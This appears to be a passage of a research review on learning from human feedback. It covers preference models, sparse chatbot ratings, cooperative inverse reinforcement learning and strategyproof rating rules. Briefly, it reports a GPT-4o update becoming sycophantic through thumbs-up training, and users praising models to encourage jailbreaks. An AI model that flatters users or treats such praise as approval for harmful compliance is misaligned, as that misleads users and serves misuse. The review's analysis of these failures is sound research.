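Suppose the vehicle starts 10 moves from its destination, so the best possible total is 50 − 10 = 40. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the destination and picks up two coins. In clip B, it makes three moves toward the destination and finds no coins.

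| | Points in the clip | Best total from its end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 13 = 37 | 40 − 36 = 4 |
| Clip B | −3 | 50 − 7 = 43 | 40 − 40 = 0 |

Both assumptions use the standard RLHF formula, but with different scores. If people compare total points, they should prefer clip A about 88 percent of the time. If they compare regret, they should prefer clip B about 98 percent of the time. So if people compare regret but the algorithm assumes they compare total points, it may learn from their votes for clip B that coins are bad.

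Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first taught all participants the rules and point values, which let the researchers compare what an algorithm learned with the true rewards. They then tried several ways of influencing people's choices toward one of the two measures. In the table, a better result means that the learned rewards led to near-perfect play more often than rewards learned from a control group.

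| Method | People per group | Toward total points | Toward low regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the measure next to each clip | 39 to 43 | Choices shifted, better result | Choices shifted, better result |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Choices shifted, worse result | Choices shifted, better result |
| Teach it in one game, then test people in another | 10 | Choices shifted, better result | No shift, better result |
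| Reword the question | 9 | Small shift, better result | No significant shift, better result |

The reworded questions were "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for total points and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?"

People's choices are easy to influence, at least in a simple game, but the evidence that influencing them helps the algorithm is weaker. The researchers judged the algorithm's results from charts, without a significance test. In one case, the result improved although people's choices had not shifted, so some of the improvements may be due to chance. In another, people learned to compare total points as intended, but the algorithm did worse. The researchers attribute this to the true rewards being hard to work out from such comparisons.

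Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where the vehicle ended up. This didn't significantly shift choices toward the intended measure, but it did shift them toward another measure, regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. This is a reasonable description of the game, because the researchers had assigned the point values and participants had no opinions of their own about a coin's value for the training to replace. If the algorithm then recovers the assigned values more accurately, the training has corrected the data.

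A chatbot's answers have no such point values. In Lambert's example of the user who panics about a presentation, an annotator might pick the gentler reply when asked about immediate outcomes and the blunter one when asked about good decision-making, and both choices can be sincere. The client chooses the question and so decides which opinion the model will learn, and nobody can check the result against a true reward.

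One possible test is to train a model on each set of answers and then ask the annotators directly which model they prefer. If annotators who learned to follow a particular measure dislike the model trained on their answers, those answers reflected the measure instead of their own view. Other people should also judge the models, because a habit the annotators formed while learning the measure might affect which model they say they prefer.

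Developers could also change the algorithm's assumption to match people better. In the experiment with two games, untrained people followed regret more closely than trained people followed total points. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that no formula will describe everyone perfectly, and that a less accurate formula may be easier for an algorithm to use. They also expect their methods to matter most for models that carry out long tasks, because the two measures are largely the same when people judge a single answer.

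### Who presses the rating buttons

Chatbot users are neither trained nor paid to rate responses, and most of them don't rate anything. In *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025), 372 software developers at Google used a coding assistant over nine weeks and pressed thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6 percent. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026), users rated fewer than 2 percent of the reports that an AI research tool wrote for them.

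Some users may not give feedback because of how the feedback tools are designed. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, reviewed 32 AI products that asked for feedback and found that the tools were often hard to find, used unclear terms and offered users little in return. *Constraining Participation* (2024) reports a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users. Among the 78 who hadn't given feedback through the interface, the most common reason was that they didn't know they could.

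The same survey found that daily users were more likely than others to press the thumbs buttons, and that people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Among the 152 people who had written comments, the most common main motive was to "contribute to AI development", and few wrote mainly to raise social or ethical concerns. The survey doesn't show whether wanting to help improve the system changes what people write. It also doesn't show how common people with this motive are among users, because the researchers recruited participants largely for having given feedback.

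A small group of volunteers can give a misleading picture of everyone else. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analyzed 42,857 ratings of Claude's answers from each of two months in late 2024, and about three quarters of them were positive. Users may have liked a smaller share of the answers than that. If they liked 60 percent but were twice as likely to rate an answer they liked as one they didn't, 75 percent of the ratings would still be positive.

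Developers nevertheless train models on such clicks. The method in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) uses heart reactions, which are rare but easy to interpret and correlated with whether users come back. Even a sincere click may be a poor guide to what makes a good answer. Frik and colleagues recount that OpenAI found the thumbs signal in its GPT-4o update had helped make the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This doesn't show that users were trying to steer the model, because those who pressed thumbs-up may have simply enjoyed the flattery.

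### What people write in their next message

Users also react to an answer in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of the Google developers' messages. It classified about 7 percent of all turns as negative and 1 percent as positive, so it detected reactions about 13 times as often as the buttons did. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, 75 percent of the classifications were correct.

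The negative messages greatly outnumber the positive ones, whereas most of the Claude ratings were positive. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different people and products. One plausible reason for the difference is that a user who writes "this doesn't work" can get a better answer in the next reply, while a satisfied user can simply move on. A model that learned only from messages could underestimate how satisfied people are, and one that learned only from rating buttons could overestimate it.

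Much of the feedback that chatbot users give contains little information. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4 percent contained feedback, often as terse as "wrong". The researchers interviewed 16 regular users and identified four obstacles. Users lacked common ground with the chatbot and had difficulty verifying its answers, communicating what was wrong, and giving enough information. The researchers then had 20 people use both ordinary ChatGPT and a version with aids for overcoming these obstacles. People gave more and better feedback with the aids. This small experiment suggests that a terse complaint is partly a product of the interface and shouldn't be taken as a sign that the user doesn't care.

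Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found far more feedback. They read 109 conversations and labeled every message after the first. In longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. Much of the difference probably comes from their definition of feedback, which included requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" because they imply that the first answer was incomplete. Most of their conversations also came from a set in which earlier researchers had marked feedback.

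Praise was rare in these conversations, and some users gave it to encourage the model to carry out harmful tasks. Liu and colleagues found this in one of their two datasets, which comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The requests that had led to praise there included many attempts at "jailbreaking", or getting a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent.

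These users may not have been thinking about training. A chatbot uses the earlier part of a conversation when it writes its next reply, so praise can influence that reply even if the developer never trains on it. But if the developer does train on the praise and takes it literally, the next model will learn that complying with harmful requests is good. The pattern also depends on who is using the chatbot. In the second dataset, WildChat, people mostly used the chatbot for everyday tasks, and the requests that led to praise were on average the best written.

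Complaints are hard to learn from too. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model write two new answers to each request that had drawn a complaint, one with the complaint in view and one from scratch. A reward model preferred the answer that took the complaint into account 48 percent of the time when its input included the complaint, but only 19 percent of the time when it didn't. An answer that satisfies one user's complaint may therefore look worse as a general answer to the question. Training on these complaints improved performance on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks.

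### Teaching a chatbot on purpose

The best-known case of users deliberately teaching a chatbot is Tay, the Microsoft bot that Twitter users corrupted in 2016. Those users could see the results within hours, but someone who presses thumbs-up in a chatbot today usually can't tell whether the click has changed anything. They may also suspect that their click is one of millions. In the dictator games, people who supplied a small share of the training data seemed to feel less responsible for the result.

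Tay also had no comparison group. Some users may have wanted to corrupt a machine that was learning from them, while others may only have wanted to see it write something shocking, as they might with any chatbot. The episode is evidence that people will teach a chatbot harmful behavior when it learns quickly and in public, but it can't be used to estimate how many would do so when training is slow and out of sight.

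### Telling people that their chats train the model

Most chatbot users already contribute to training. Six leading US companies train their models on users' conversations, and only some let people opt out, according to Stanford HAI's *Be careful what you tell your AI chatbot*. People who know this might disclose less, behave more politely or correct the chatbot more often. No controlled study seems to have tested any of these possibilities.

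Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues are among those who state as fact that annotators often adjust their answers when they believe the answers will shape a learning system. But participants in the research they cite, by Treiman and colleagues, played ultimatum games and didn't label anything, so the findings apply to annotators only by analogy.

The closest experiments to a real training notice also use the ultimatum game. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026), in *Opting In?*, told some players that their answers could train an AI for future participants. In the first experiment, some of these players could choose whether to allow this, and could read more about how the AI would use their data. Most opted in, and most didn't read the details. People who opted in without reading them played much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read them rejected more unfair offers. In the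 second experiment, players spent about as long reading a detailed notice as a brief one, and the two notices changed their behavior about equally.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that a notice changes behavior only if people engage with it. This would fit their earlier experiments, in which a reminder on the screen in every round was hard to miss. But players in the new study chose whether to read the details, and those who did may already have cared more about fairness. To rule this out, the researchers would have to require a randomly chosen group to read them.

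If the conclusion holds for chatbots, a notice that few people read will have little effect on users' average behavior. Suppose 20 percent of users read it and correct the chatbot in an extra 15 percent of their conversations. Across all users, the share of conversations with a correction would rise by only 3 percentage points. The data would come from both people who are consciously training the model and people who aren't, and the developer might not know which are which.

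Consent can also change the data without changing anyone's behavior. If the people who care most about privacy opt out, the remaining conversations will come from people who disclose more. A developer who compared conversations from before and after adding an opt-out might wrongly conclude that users had become more open.

The evidence on privacy is mixed. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes earlier studies in which users doubted the security of their chats, and others in which they shared health conditions, passport numbers and other sensitive details. So general unease doesn't stop people from disclosing a great deal. A more specific reminder about privacy might make them more careful. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), people used a chatbot with a privacy panel,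 and several said afterward that they had become more careful. One said they now remove or fake private details before sending a message. But these are self-reports about the effect of a privacy tool, and people who have just taken part in a privacy study may feel they ought to say they learned something.

A chatbot company could test the effect of a training notice by randomly assigning users to three groups. The first group would read that their chats train the model, the second would read that staff may review their chats but no model will learn from them, and the third would see only the usual welcome message. Comparing the first two groups would help separate users' reactions to training a model from their reactions to being watched. The notices would have to be true, so the company would have to exclude the second group's chats from training.

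The test would need many users, because ratings are rare. If people rated 0.6 percent of replies without the notice and 0.8 percent with it, the researchers would need about 27,000 replies in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need even more in practice, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. A study the size of the Google study, which had about 36,000 turns in total, would be too small if divided into three groups.

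## Whether a robot should assume it is being taught

When only some of the people supplying data are teaching, a developer has to decide how the learner should interpret the data. The learner can be literal, or it can be pedagogic, which means it interprets everything as teaching. Roboticists have studied this choice most closely, in settings where the person and the robot have the same goal.

### A game in which only the person knows the goal

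*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes learning from people as a game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the human's reward function. Only the human knows that function. The robot starts with a probability for each possible function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. The robot gets more reward if it knows what the human wants. Because the reward is shared, both gain if the human teaches and the robot learns, although the rules don't include teaching.

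Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that people act as if no robot were there. But someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a robot doesn't show it where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot is left on the hot plate. The cooperative IRL game also rules out a simpler mistake, in which a robot learns that people want coffee in the morning and starts to want coffee for itself, because the robot's goal is always to get the human what the human wants.

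In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a person values each paperclip at θ points and each staple at 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 points and a staple 0.51. Someone acting alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. Seeing this, a literal robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9, when it could have made 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 points but gains 4.1 from what the robot then makes.

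Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51 of each, worth 51. The person should therefore make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55), whereas someone acting alone would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The person in this example does better by teaching the robot, even though the robot doesn't expect to be taught. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to teach. In their simulation, a robot learned from routes across a grid with several rewarding areas. Demonstrators who went straight to the best area taught the robot little about the others. Those who planned their route around what the robot would infer visited more of the good areas, and the robot learned better from them on every measure.

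To play the best pair of strategies in such a game, the human and the robot would have to agree on a plan beforehand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, because a designer can program the robot but not the person.

### A robot that expects hints

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) replaced the perfect human with one who makes mistakes. The simulated person follows the usual formula for imperfect choices, exp(β · Q), but Q now includes the effect of the action on what the robot will believe and do next. The robot assumes people choose this way and updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule. This makes it a kind of pedagogic learner, which Fisac and colleagues call pragmatic by analogy with a listener who uses more than the literal words to work out what a speaker means.

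In one example, a person wants soup, but the robot initially considers salad more likely. Only the salad needs spinach. On the second turn, the person waits instead of adding any. The pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup. A literal robot fails to work out the recipe from the same actions.

Fisac and colleagues then simulated a kitchen with four possible recipes. The table shows how often the pair cooked the right one.

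| How reliably the person picks the best action | Literal person and literal robot | Teaching person and pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 (erratic) | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Always | 71% | 100% |

The gains are large, but the simulated people behaved exactly as the robot assumed. The comparison also changes both the person and the robot at once, so much of the pragmatic robot's success may come from having a better teacher.

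In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) varied the two separately in a similar cooking task. These are the success rates for simulated people who sometimes make mistakes, paired with robots that allow for mistakes.

| | Robot expects teaching | Robot expects literal behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Person teaches | 97% | 75% |
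| Person acts literally | 41% | 48% |

Whether the person was teaching affected the robot's success more than whether the robot assumed it was being taught. Even a robot that didn't expect teaching succeeded much more often with a person who was teaching than with one who wasn't.

Malik and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of virtual robot. Participants were told that one was a "student" that expected to be taught and the other an "observer" that would learn by watching them. The student did significantly better only in the hardest version, which had five recipes, but ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they behaved the same way with both robots. One had always chosen ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible", so at least some people teach a robot even when they know it doesn't expect it. The sample was tiny, though,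 and ten of the participants had a technical background. The name "student" may also have made that robot more appealing.

### Grass or pavement

Milli and Dragan examined what happens if the robot is wrong about the person. In their example, a robot needs to know whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that it may use the pavement, and it starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden. It then sees a person walk on the pavement.

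If the grass is allowed, a literal person walks on each surface half the time. If it is forbidden, they always use the pavement. A literal robot therefore puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at 1 / (1 + 1/2), or 2/3.

A teacher considers what this robot will conclude. If the grass is allowed, walking on it makes the robot certain of that, while walking on the pavement makes the robot give it a probability of only 1/3. A teacher who chooses between the surfaces in proportion to these probabilities walks on the grass three quarters of the time and on the pavement one quarter. If a pedagogic robot expects this teacher and sees them walk on the pavement, it puts the probability that the grass is forbidden at 1 / (1 + 1/4), or 0.8. A robot that expects a perfect teacher, who would always use the grass if it were allowed, puts it at 1.

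If the person was literal, the correct probability that the grass is off limits is 2/3. The first pedagogic robot is overconfident, and the one that expects perfect teaching is certain of a conclusion that will be false a third of the time. That robot also can't correct itself, even if the person walks across the lawn the next day, because it gives zero probability to the grass being allowed and Bayes' rule can't raise a probability from zero.

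Repetition makes the milder error worse at first. If a literal person happens to use the pavement three times, the probability that the grass is forbidden should be 1 / (1 + 1/8), or 89 percent. The pedagogic robot calculates 1 / (1 + 1/64), or 98 percent.

The opposite mistake leaves a robot with too little confidence. A literal robot that sees a perfect teacher on the pavement still assigns a one-in-three probability to the grass being allowed.

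How much these errors matter depends on what the robot does next. Suppose a shortcut across the grass is worth 3 points if the grass is allowed and loses 1 point if it is forbidden, while staying on the pavement is worth nothing. The robot should then take the shortcut if the probability that the grass is forbidden is below 0.75. After seeing someone on the pavement, the literal robot takes it (0.67) and the pedagogic robot doesn't (0.8). Both take it after seeing someone on the grass. If the grass is allowed half the time and the teacher is the imperfect one, they earn these averages:

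| | Pedagogic robot | Literal robot |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching person | 1.125 | 1 |
| Literal person | 0.75 | 1 |

### Which mistake is safer

Milli and Dragan prove that these four pairings have the same ranking in every game where the person and the robot share a payoff, although some of them may tie. If U(person, robot) is the payoff of a pair, the proof takes three lines:

1. U(teaching, pedagogic) ≥ U(teaching, literal), because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best possible response to a teaching person.
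2. U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal), because the teacher has adapted to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person would.
3. U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pedagogic), because the literal robot is by definition the best possible response to a literal person.

The second and third lines together show that a literal robot paired with a person who teaches never does worse than a pedagogic robot paired with a literal person. The proof holds even when people teach imperfectly, as long as their efforts don't backfire. It also assumes a shared payoff, so it doesn't cover people who want to pull the learner away from what others want.

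In Malik and colleagues' results, the success rates for people who make mistakes follow this ranking, at 97, 75, 48 and 41 percent. For people who never make mistakes, the last two pairs were in the opposite order (70 and 74 percent), presumably by chance.

However, the proof compares a pair that includes a teacher with one that doesn't, and a designer can choose the robot but not the person. The proof guarantees that a literal robot's worst result is at least as good as a pedagogic robot's worst. Which robot does better on average depends on how many people teach. In the grass example, the pedagogic robot does better on average if more than two thirds of people teach. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen, it would succeed more often if more than about a quarter did, because it gained 22 percentage points with teachers and lost 7 with literal people. The literal robot is therefore easiest to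 justify when teachers are rare or when avoiding a bad worst case matters more than a good average.

### Real teachers

Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on people's demonstrations from the colored-tile experiment. Each robot had to pick the correct reward function from eight. The pedagogic robot used Ho and colleagues' belief-planning model, with settings chosen to match those demonstrations.

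As the proof predicts, the literal robot was significantly more accurate with people who were showing the task than the pedagogic robot was with people who were just doing it. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. Expecting teaching was a clear advantage with simulated teachers, but this result suggests that the advantage disappears with real ones.

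Part of the explanation is that some people in the showing group didn't teach much. The literal model fit 89.7 percent of the doing group better than the teaching model did, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 percent of the showing group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a showing group in which 70 percent of people taught and the rest acted literally, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90 percent, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed.

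They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and literal behavior from step to step. An even mix best fit the showing group as a whole, but the best mix varied widely from person to person. The pedagogic robot was right 97 percent of the time with simulated people who all used the even mix, but its accuracy fell to 90 percent again when the simulation used each person's own mix.

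That still leaves the pedagogic robot ahead of the literal one in the simulations, so real teachers must also differ from the model in other ways. Milli and Dragan consider these unknown differences the better reason to prefer a literal robot. Human observers of these demonstrations, however, did slightly better when told to expect teaching, perhaps because they have a better idea than the robot of how people teach.

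### Better predictions and worse conclusions

Milli and Dragan found that giving the pedagogic robot a more accurate model of people did not make its guesses about the reward function more accurate. The model they gave it, the step-by-step mixture, predicted the showing group's behavior far better than either pure model did.

They use a nine-item example to explain how this can happen. People pursue one of two goals, A or B, by taking one of three actions. The data contain three people with goal A, of whom two took action 1 and one took action 2, and six people with goal B, of whom two took action 2 and four took action 3. Two models of people agree about goal A but not about goal B:

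| Probability of each action | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal A, both models | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Goal B, first model | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Goal B, second model | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The first model predicts the nine actions better. The product of the probabilities it gives them is (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³, four times the second model's (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵.

To infer goals, a robot starts with even odds on A and B and applies Bayes' rule. Actions 1 and 3 reveal the goal under both models, so only the three people who took action 2 matter, one with goal A and two with goal B. The first model gives each goal a probability of 1/2 after action 2, so the probability it assigns to the three true goals is (1/2)³, or 0.125. The second model gives A a probability of 1/3 and B a probability of 2/3, so it scores 1/3 × (2/3)², or 0.148. The worse predictor is the better guide to what people want.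 (Milli and Dragan print the last exponent as 3, which would reverse the result, but their own table of probabilities gives 2.)

The example depends on a second error. The robot starts by treating goals A and B as equally likely, but twice as many people in the data have goal B. The second model overestimates how often people with goal B take action 2, which happens to cancel the error in the starting odds. If the robot started with the right odds, the first model would score 0.148 and the second 0.128, and the model that better predicts people's actions would also better help the robot infer their goals.

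The warning still applies to robots whose models are wrong in several ways, since correcting one error can expose another. A model can also improve its predictions by getting better at predicting things unrelated to the goal. If a new model of kitchen behavior is better at predicting how often people pause but slightly worse at predicting when they reach for the spinach, it may score better overall and still be worse at inferring whether someone is making soup or salad.

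Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a more hopeful answer. They show that tiny, specially constructed biases in behavior can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of people. Halving the model's error then halves the limit on the reward's error, so work on better models should eventually make the inferred reward more accurate, even if a particular improvement does not.

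The kind of error matters as well as its size. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that assuming the wrong type of person harmed a robot's inferences much more than people's irrationality itself did. For example, a shortsighted person may go to a small reward nearby because they don't see a larger one farther away. A robot that assumes they saw both will conclude that the small reward is nearly as good. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) found that some errors about which options a person had did much less harm than others, and suggests that designers deliberately lean toward the safer ones. Milli and Dragan make the same kind of argument for the literal robot.

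### Working out how each person teaches

A robot can allow for both interpretations instead of choosing one for everyone. Suppose it knows that half of all people teach. If the grass is allowed, it expects to see someone on the pavement 0.5 × 1/4 + 0.5 × 1/2, or 37.5 percent of the time. After seeing a person there, it calculates a 1 / (1 + 0.375), or 73 percent, probability that the grass is forbidden, and takes the shortcut. If 70 percent of people teach, the probability is 75.5 percent, and the robot stays on the pavement. Each is the better choice on average, so a robot that knows the right proportions never does worse on average than one with a fixed interpretation. Allowing for both didn't help in the tile data, where real teachers matched neither model closely.

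A robot could also estimate each person's style by watching them on lawns where it has already learned that the grass is allowed. A literal person uses the pavement there half the time and a teacher a quarter of the time, so three pavement walks in a row are eight times as likely from a literal person as from a teacher. If the robot then saw this person on the pavement at a new lawn, it would put the probability that the grass is forbidden at only 68 percent. This works only if the person doesn't know what the robot has already learned. Someone who knows that the robot has learned the rule for a lawn has no reason to teach there, and would look literal even if they teach elsewhere.

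In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) tested a learner that makes no assumption about whether its teacher is teaching. Both teacher and learner were simulated robot arms with three colored blocks. Suppose the red and green blocks are side by side and the goal is to have blue next to green. If the teacher moves the blue block to the green one, it may end up near the red one too, and the learner can't tell which of the two the goal involves. A pedagogic teacher instead moves the green block away from the red one and over to the blue one.

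The learner interprets a demonstration by calculating which goal would have made its own program move that way. After reaching a goal while practicing, the pragmatic version also infers from its own movements which goal it was pursuing, and it earns an extra reward if it is right. This makes its movements toward different goals more distinct, which makes the teacher's movements easier to interpret. Each score in the table is the rate at which the learner identified the goal multiplied by the rate at which it could reach it.

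| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogic teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.62 | 0.82 |

With few demonstrations, a pragmatic learner with an ordinary teacher did better than a literal learner with a pedagogic one. This is compatible with Milli and Dragan's ranking, though it seems to contradict it, because their proof concerns a robot whose behavior is the best response to a teacher. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues' learner has no model of its teacher that could be wrong. Their results show that a learner can get better at interpreting demonstrations without assuming why people move as they do. Since no people took part, the results don't show whether the method would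 work on human movements, which a robot arm may not be able to match.

### Speakers who leave things out

People who teach in words create a similar problem, because the learner has to decide how much to infer from what they don't say. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) describes a learner with two rules for this. If a teacher mentions "pink circles" without saying whether they are good or bad, the learner assumes they are good. It also gradually lowers its estimate of how much unmentioned things matter. Both rules suit a teacher who mentions important things first, but the second would mislead the learner if blue squares mattered and the teacher hadn't mentioned them yet.

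Inferring a speaker's intent helps with some kinds of statement more than others. *How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) compared a literal listener with a pragmatic one on 2,772 statements from people in an experiment. The pragmatic listener also inferred how far ahead the speaker was planning. It earned substantially more from instructions, which say what to do now, because it could work out the values behind them and use these in new situations. It did slightly worse than the literal listener with descriptions, which state the values directly. If someone says that red berries are worth 2 points, the listener already has the information it needs, and looking for a hidden meaning can only distort it.

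In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested whether listeners can learn when to stop making such inferences. Builders stacked colored blocks by following instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each speaker gave eight complete instructions and 12 that left out the color or the number of blocks. If a speaker has just asked for a blue tower and then says "stack two blocks", most people assume these should be blue too. Such assumptions are always right for Pia but wrong for eight of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions, although what Lisa says explicitly is reliable. Builders saw the intended structure after every attempt, so they could learn how the speakers differed.

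In the first experiment, builders rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Human builders continued to trust Lisa's complete instructions but became less confident about her incomplete ones. Three language models from 2025 showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. Their ratings for incomplete instructions were lower with Lisa than with Pia, by 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5.

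In the second experiment, the models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and each question took away 5. A builder who asks and then builds correctly earns 5 points. Guessing what Pia means earns 10, so a builder should never ask her. The usual assumption about Lisa's incomplete instructions is right a third of the time, and building on it loses 3.3 points on average, so a builder should ask about all 12 of those instructions.

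| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

None of the models adapted much to the speaker. GPT-5.1 had shown the largest difference in confidence but almost never asked either speaker a question. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every incomplete instruction. Even if it built everything correctly, asking about Pia's 12 incomplete instructions would earn 60 points, while trusting her would earn 120. The models had detected that Lisa was harder to follow but not why. When asked about the two speakers afterward, they said that Lisa left out information more often, although both did so equally often.

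People adapted more than the models did. Half of the human builders (40 people) asked at least one question. This group asked questions in 27.5 percent of Pia's trials and 37.1 percent of Lisa's, even though nobody answered them. The comparison is rough, because people had to type their questions but lost no points for asking.

In *Flout at Your Own Risk*, VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) varied how the listener interprets instructions. In their game, three language models each see one side of a target structure and direct a fourth, the builder, which can test possible moves before making one. The researchers told some builders to take messages at face value, told others to consider how accurate, relevant and clear each message was, and gave a third group no guidance.

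When GPT-4.1-mini gave the directions, builders that considered the messages in this way completed a further 8.7 percent of the structure on average, compared with 5.8 percent for those without guidance, a difference of borderline statistical significance. When the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave the directions, there was no real difference between the two groups, at 8.4 and 7.9 percent. VanderHoeven and colleagues suggest that the newer model already phrases its directions so that a literal listener can follow them. When directions are that clear, a more sophisticated listener has little to add. Similarly, a good teacher helped even the literal robot in Malik and colleagues' kitchen experiment.

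### Making the robot easier to teach

Milli and Dragan suggest putting less effort into interpreting people and more into helping them teach. They argue that simpler robots might be better if people can predict what such a robot will conclude. The second line of their proof supports this, because with a literal robot, good teaching can only raise the payoff, whether or not the robot knows it is being taught.

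A robot can also help by revealing what it has learned. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2025) proposes a robot that models what its teacher believes about it. In the test card game, a person sorts cards into three piles by a secret rule, such as one color per pile, and the robot comments after each card. If the first card is the three of diamonds, the robot can't tell whether the pile is for red cards or for diamonds. If it says only "Reds belong in Pile 1", the teacher may think the robot has understood and move on.

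Callaghan and colleagues propose that the robot begin each comment with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if", depending on its confidence. A teacher who hears that the robot is unsure about red cards can play a heart next, or stop playing red cards if the robot says "I know", which saves time if the robot is right. The researchers plan to measure how many rounds the robot needs and how often teachers wrongly believe it has learned the rule, but they have not yet reported results.

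Such comments would also make it less important for the robot to guess correctly whether a person is teaching. A robot that has seen someone on the pavement could say, "I'm unsure if the grass is forbidden." If that person had chosen the pavement without thinking about the robot, they would then have a reason to step onto the grass.

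## Raters who misreport to pull a shared model their way

Raters who train one chatbot for everybody may want different things from it. If one wants a politer chatbot and another a blunter one, both have a reason to exaggerate their preferences. Someone who steps onto the grass to inform a robot has no such reason, because the person and the robot both gain if it reaches the right conclusion. A rule for pooling feedback is strategyproof if no rater can ever get a better result by misreporting.

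### Averages and medians

Suppose three raters want a chatbot to put weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 on politeness, on a scale from 0 to 1, and each is happier the closer the result is to their own number. If the developer averages honest reports, the weight is 0.53. The third rater can raise it to 0.57 by reporting 1.0. The first rater can then lower it to 0.50 by reporting 0. After that, nobody can gain by changing their report, since the first and third raters are already at the ends of the scale and the second has exactly the weight they want. The outcome is reasonable, but the developer's records now show two raters as more extreme than they are.

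If the developer takes the median (the middle report) instead, the weight is 0.5. It stays there if the third rater reports 1.0, and a report below 0.5 would move it further from 0.9. The economist Hervé Moulin showed that rules of this kind are strategyproof when each person has one ideal value and likes others less the farther they are from it. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) calls this result famous. A group also can't misreport in a way that benefits all its members, according to *Proxy Voting for Better Outcomes* (2016). The third rater could raise the median only with help from one of the other two, and that helper would end up with a weight further from their own ideal.

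The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far away the other raters are. It would still be 0.5 if the third rater wanted 0.51. Whether people are worse off with the median than with the average depends on how their dissatisfaction grows with distance from their ideals. The median has the smallest total distance from the three ideals (0.70, against 0.73 for the average). But if being twice as far away is four times as bad, the average is slightly better.

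### What one strategic rater can do

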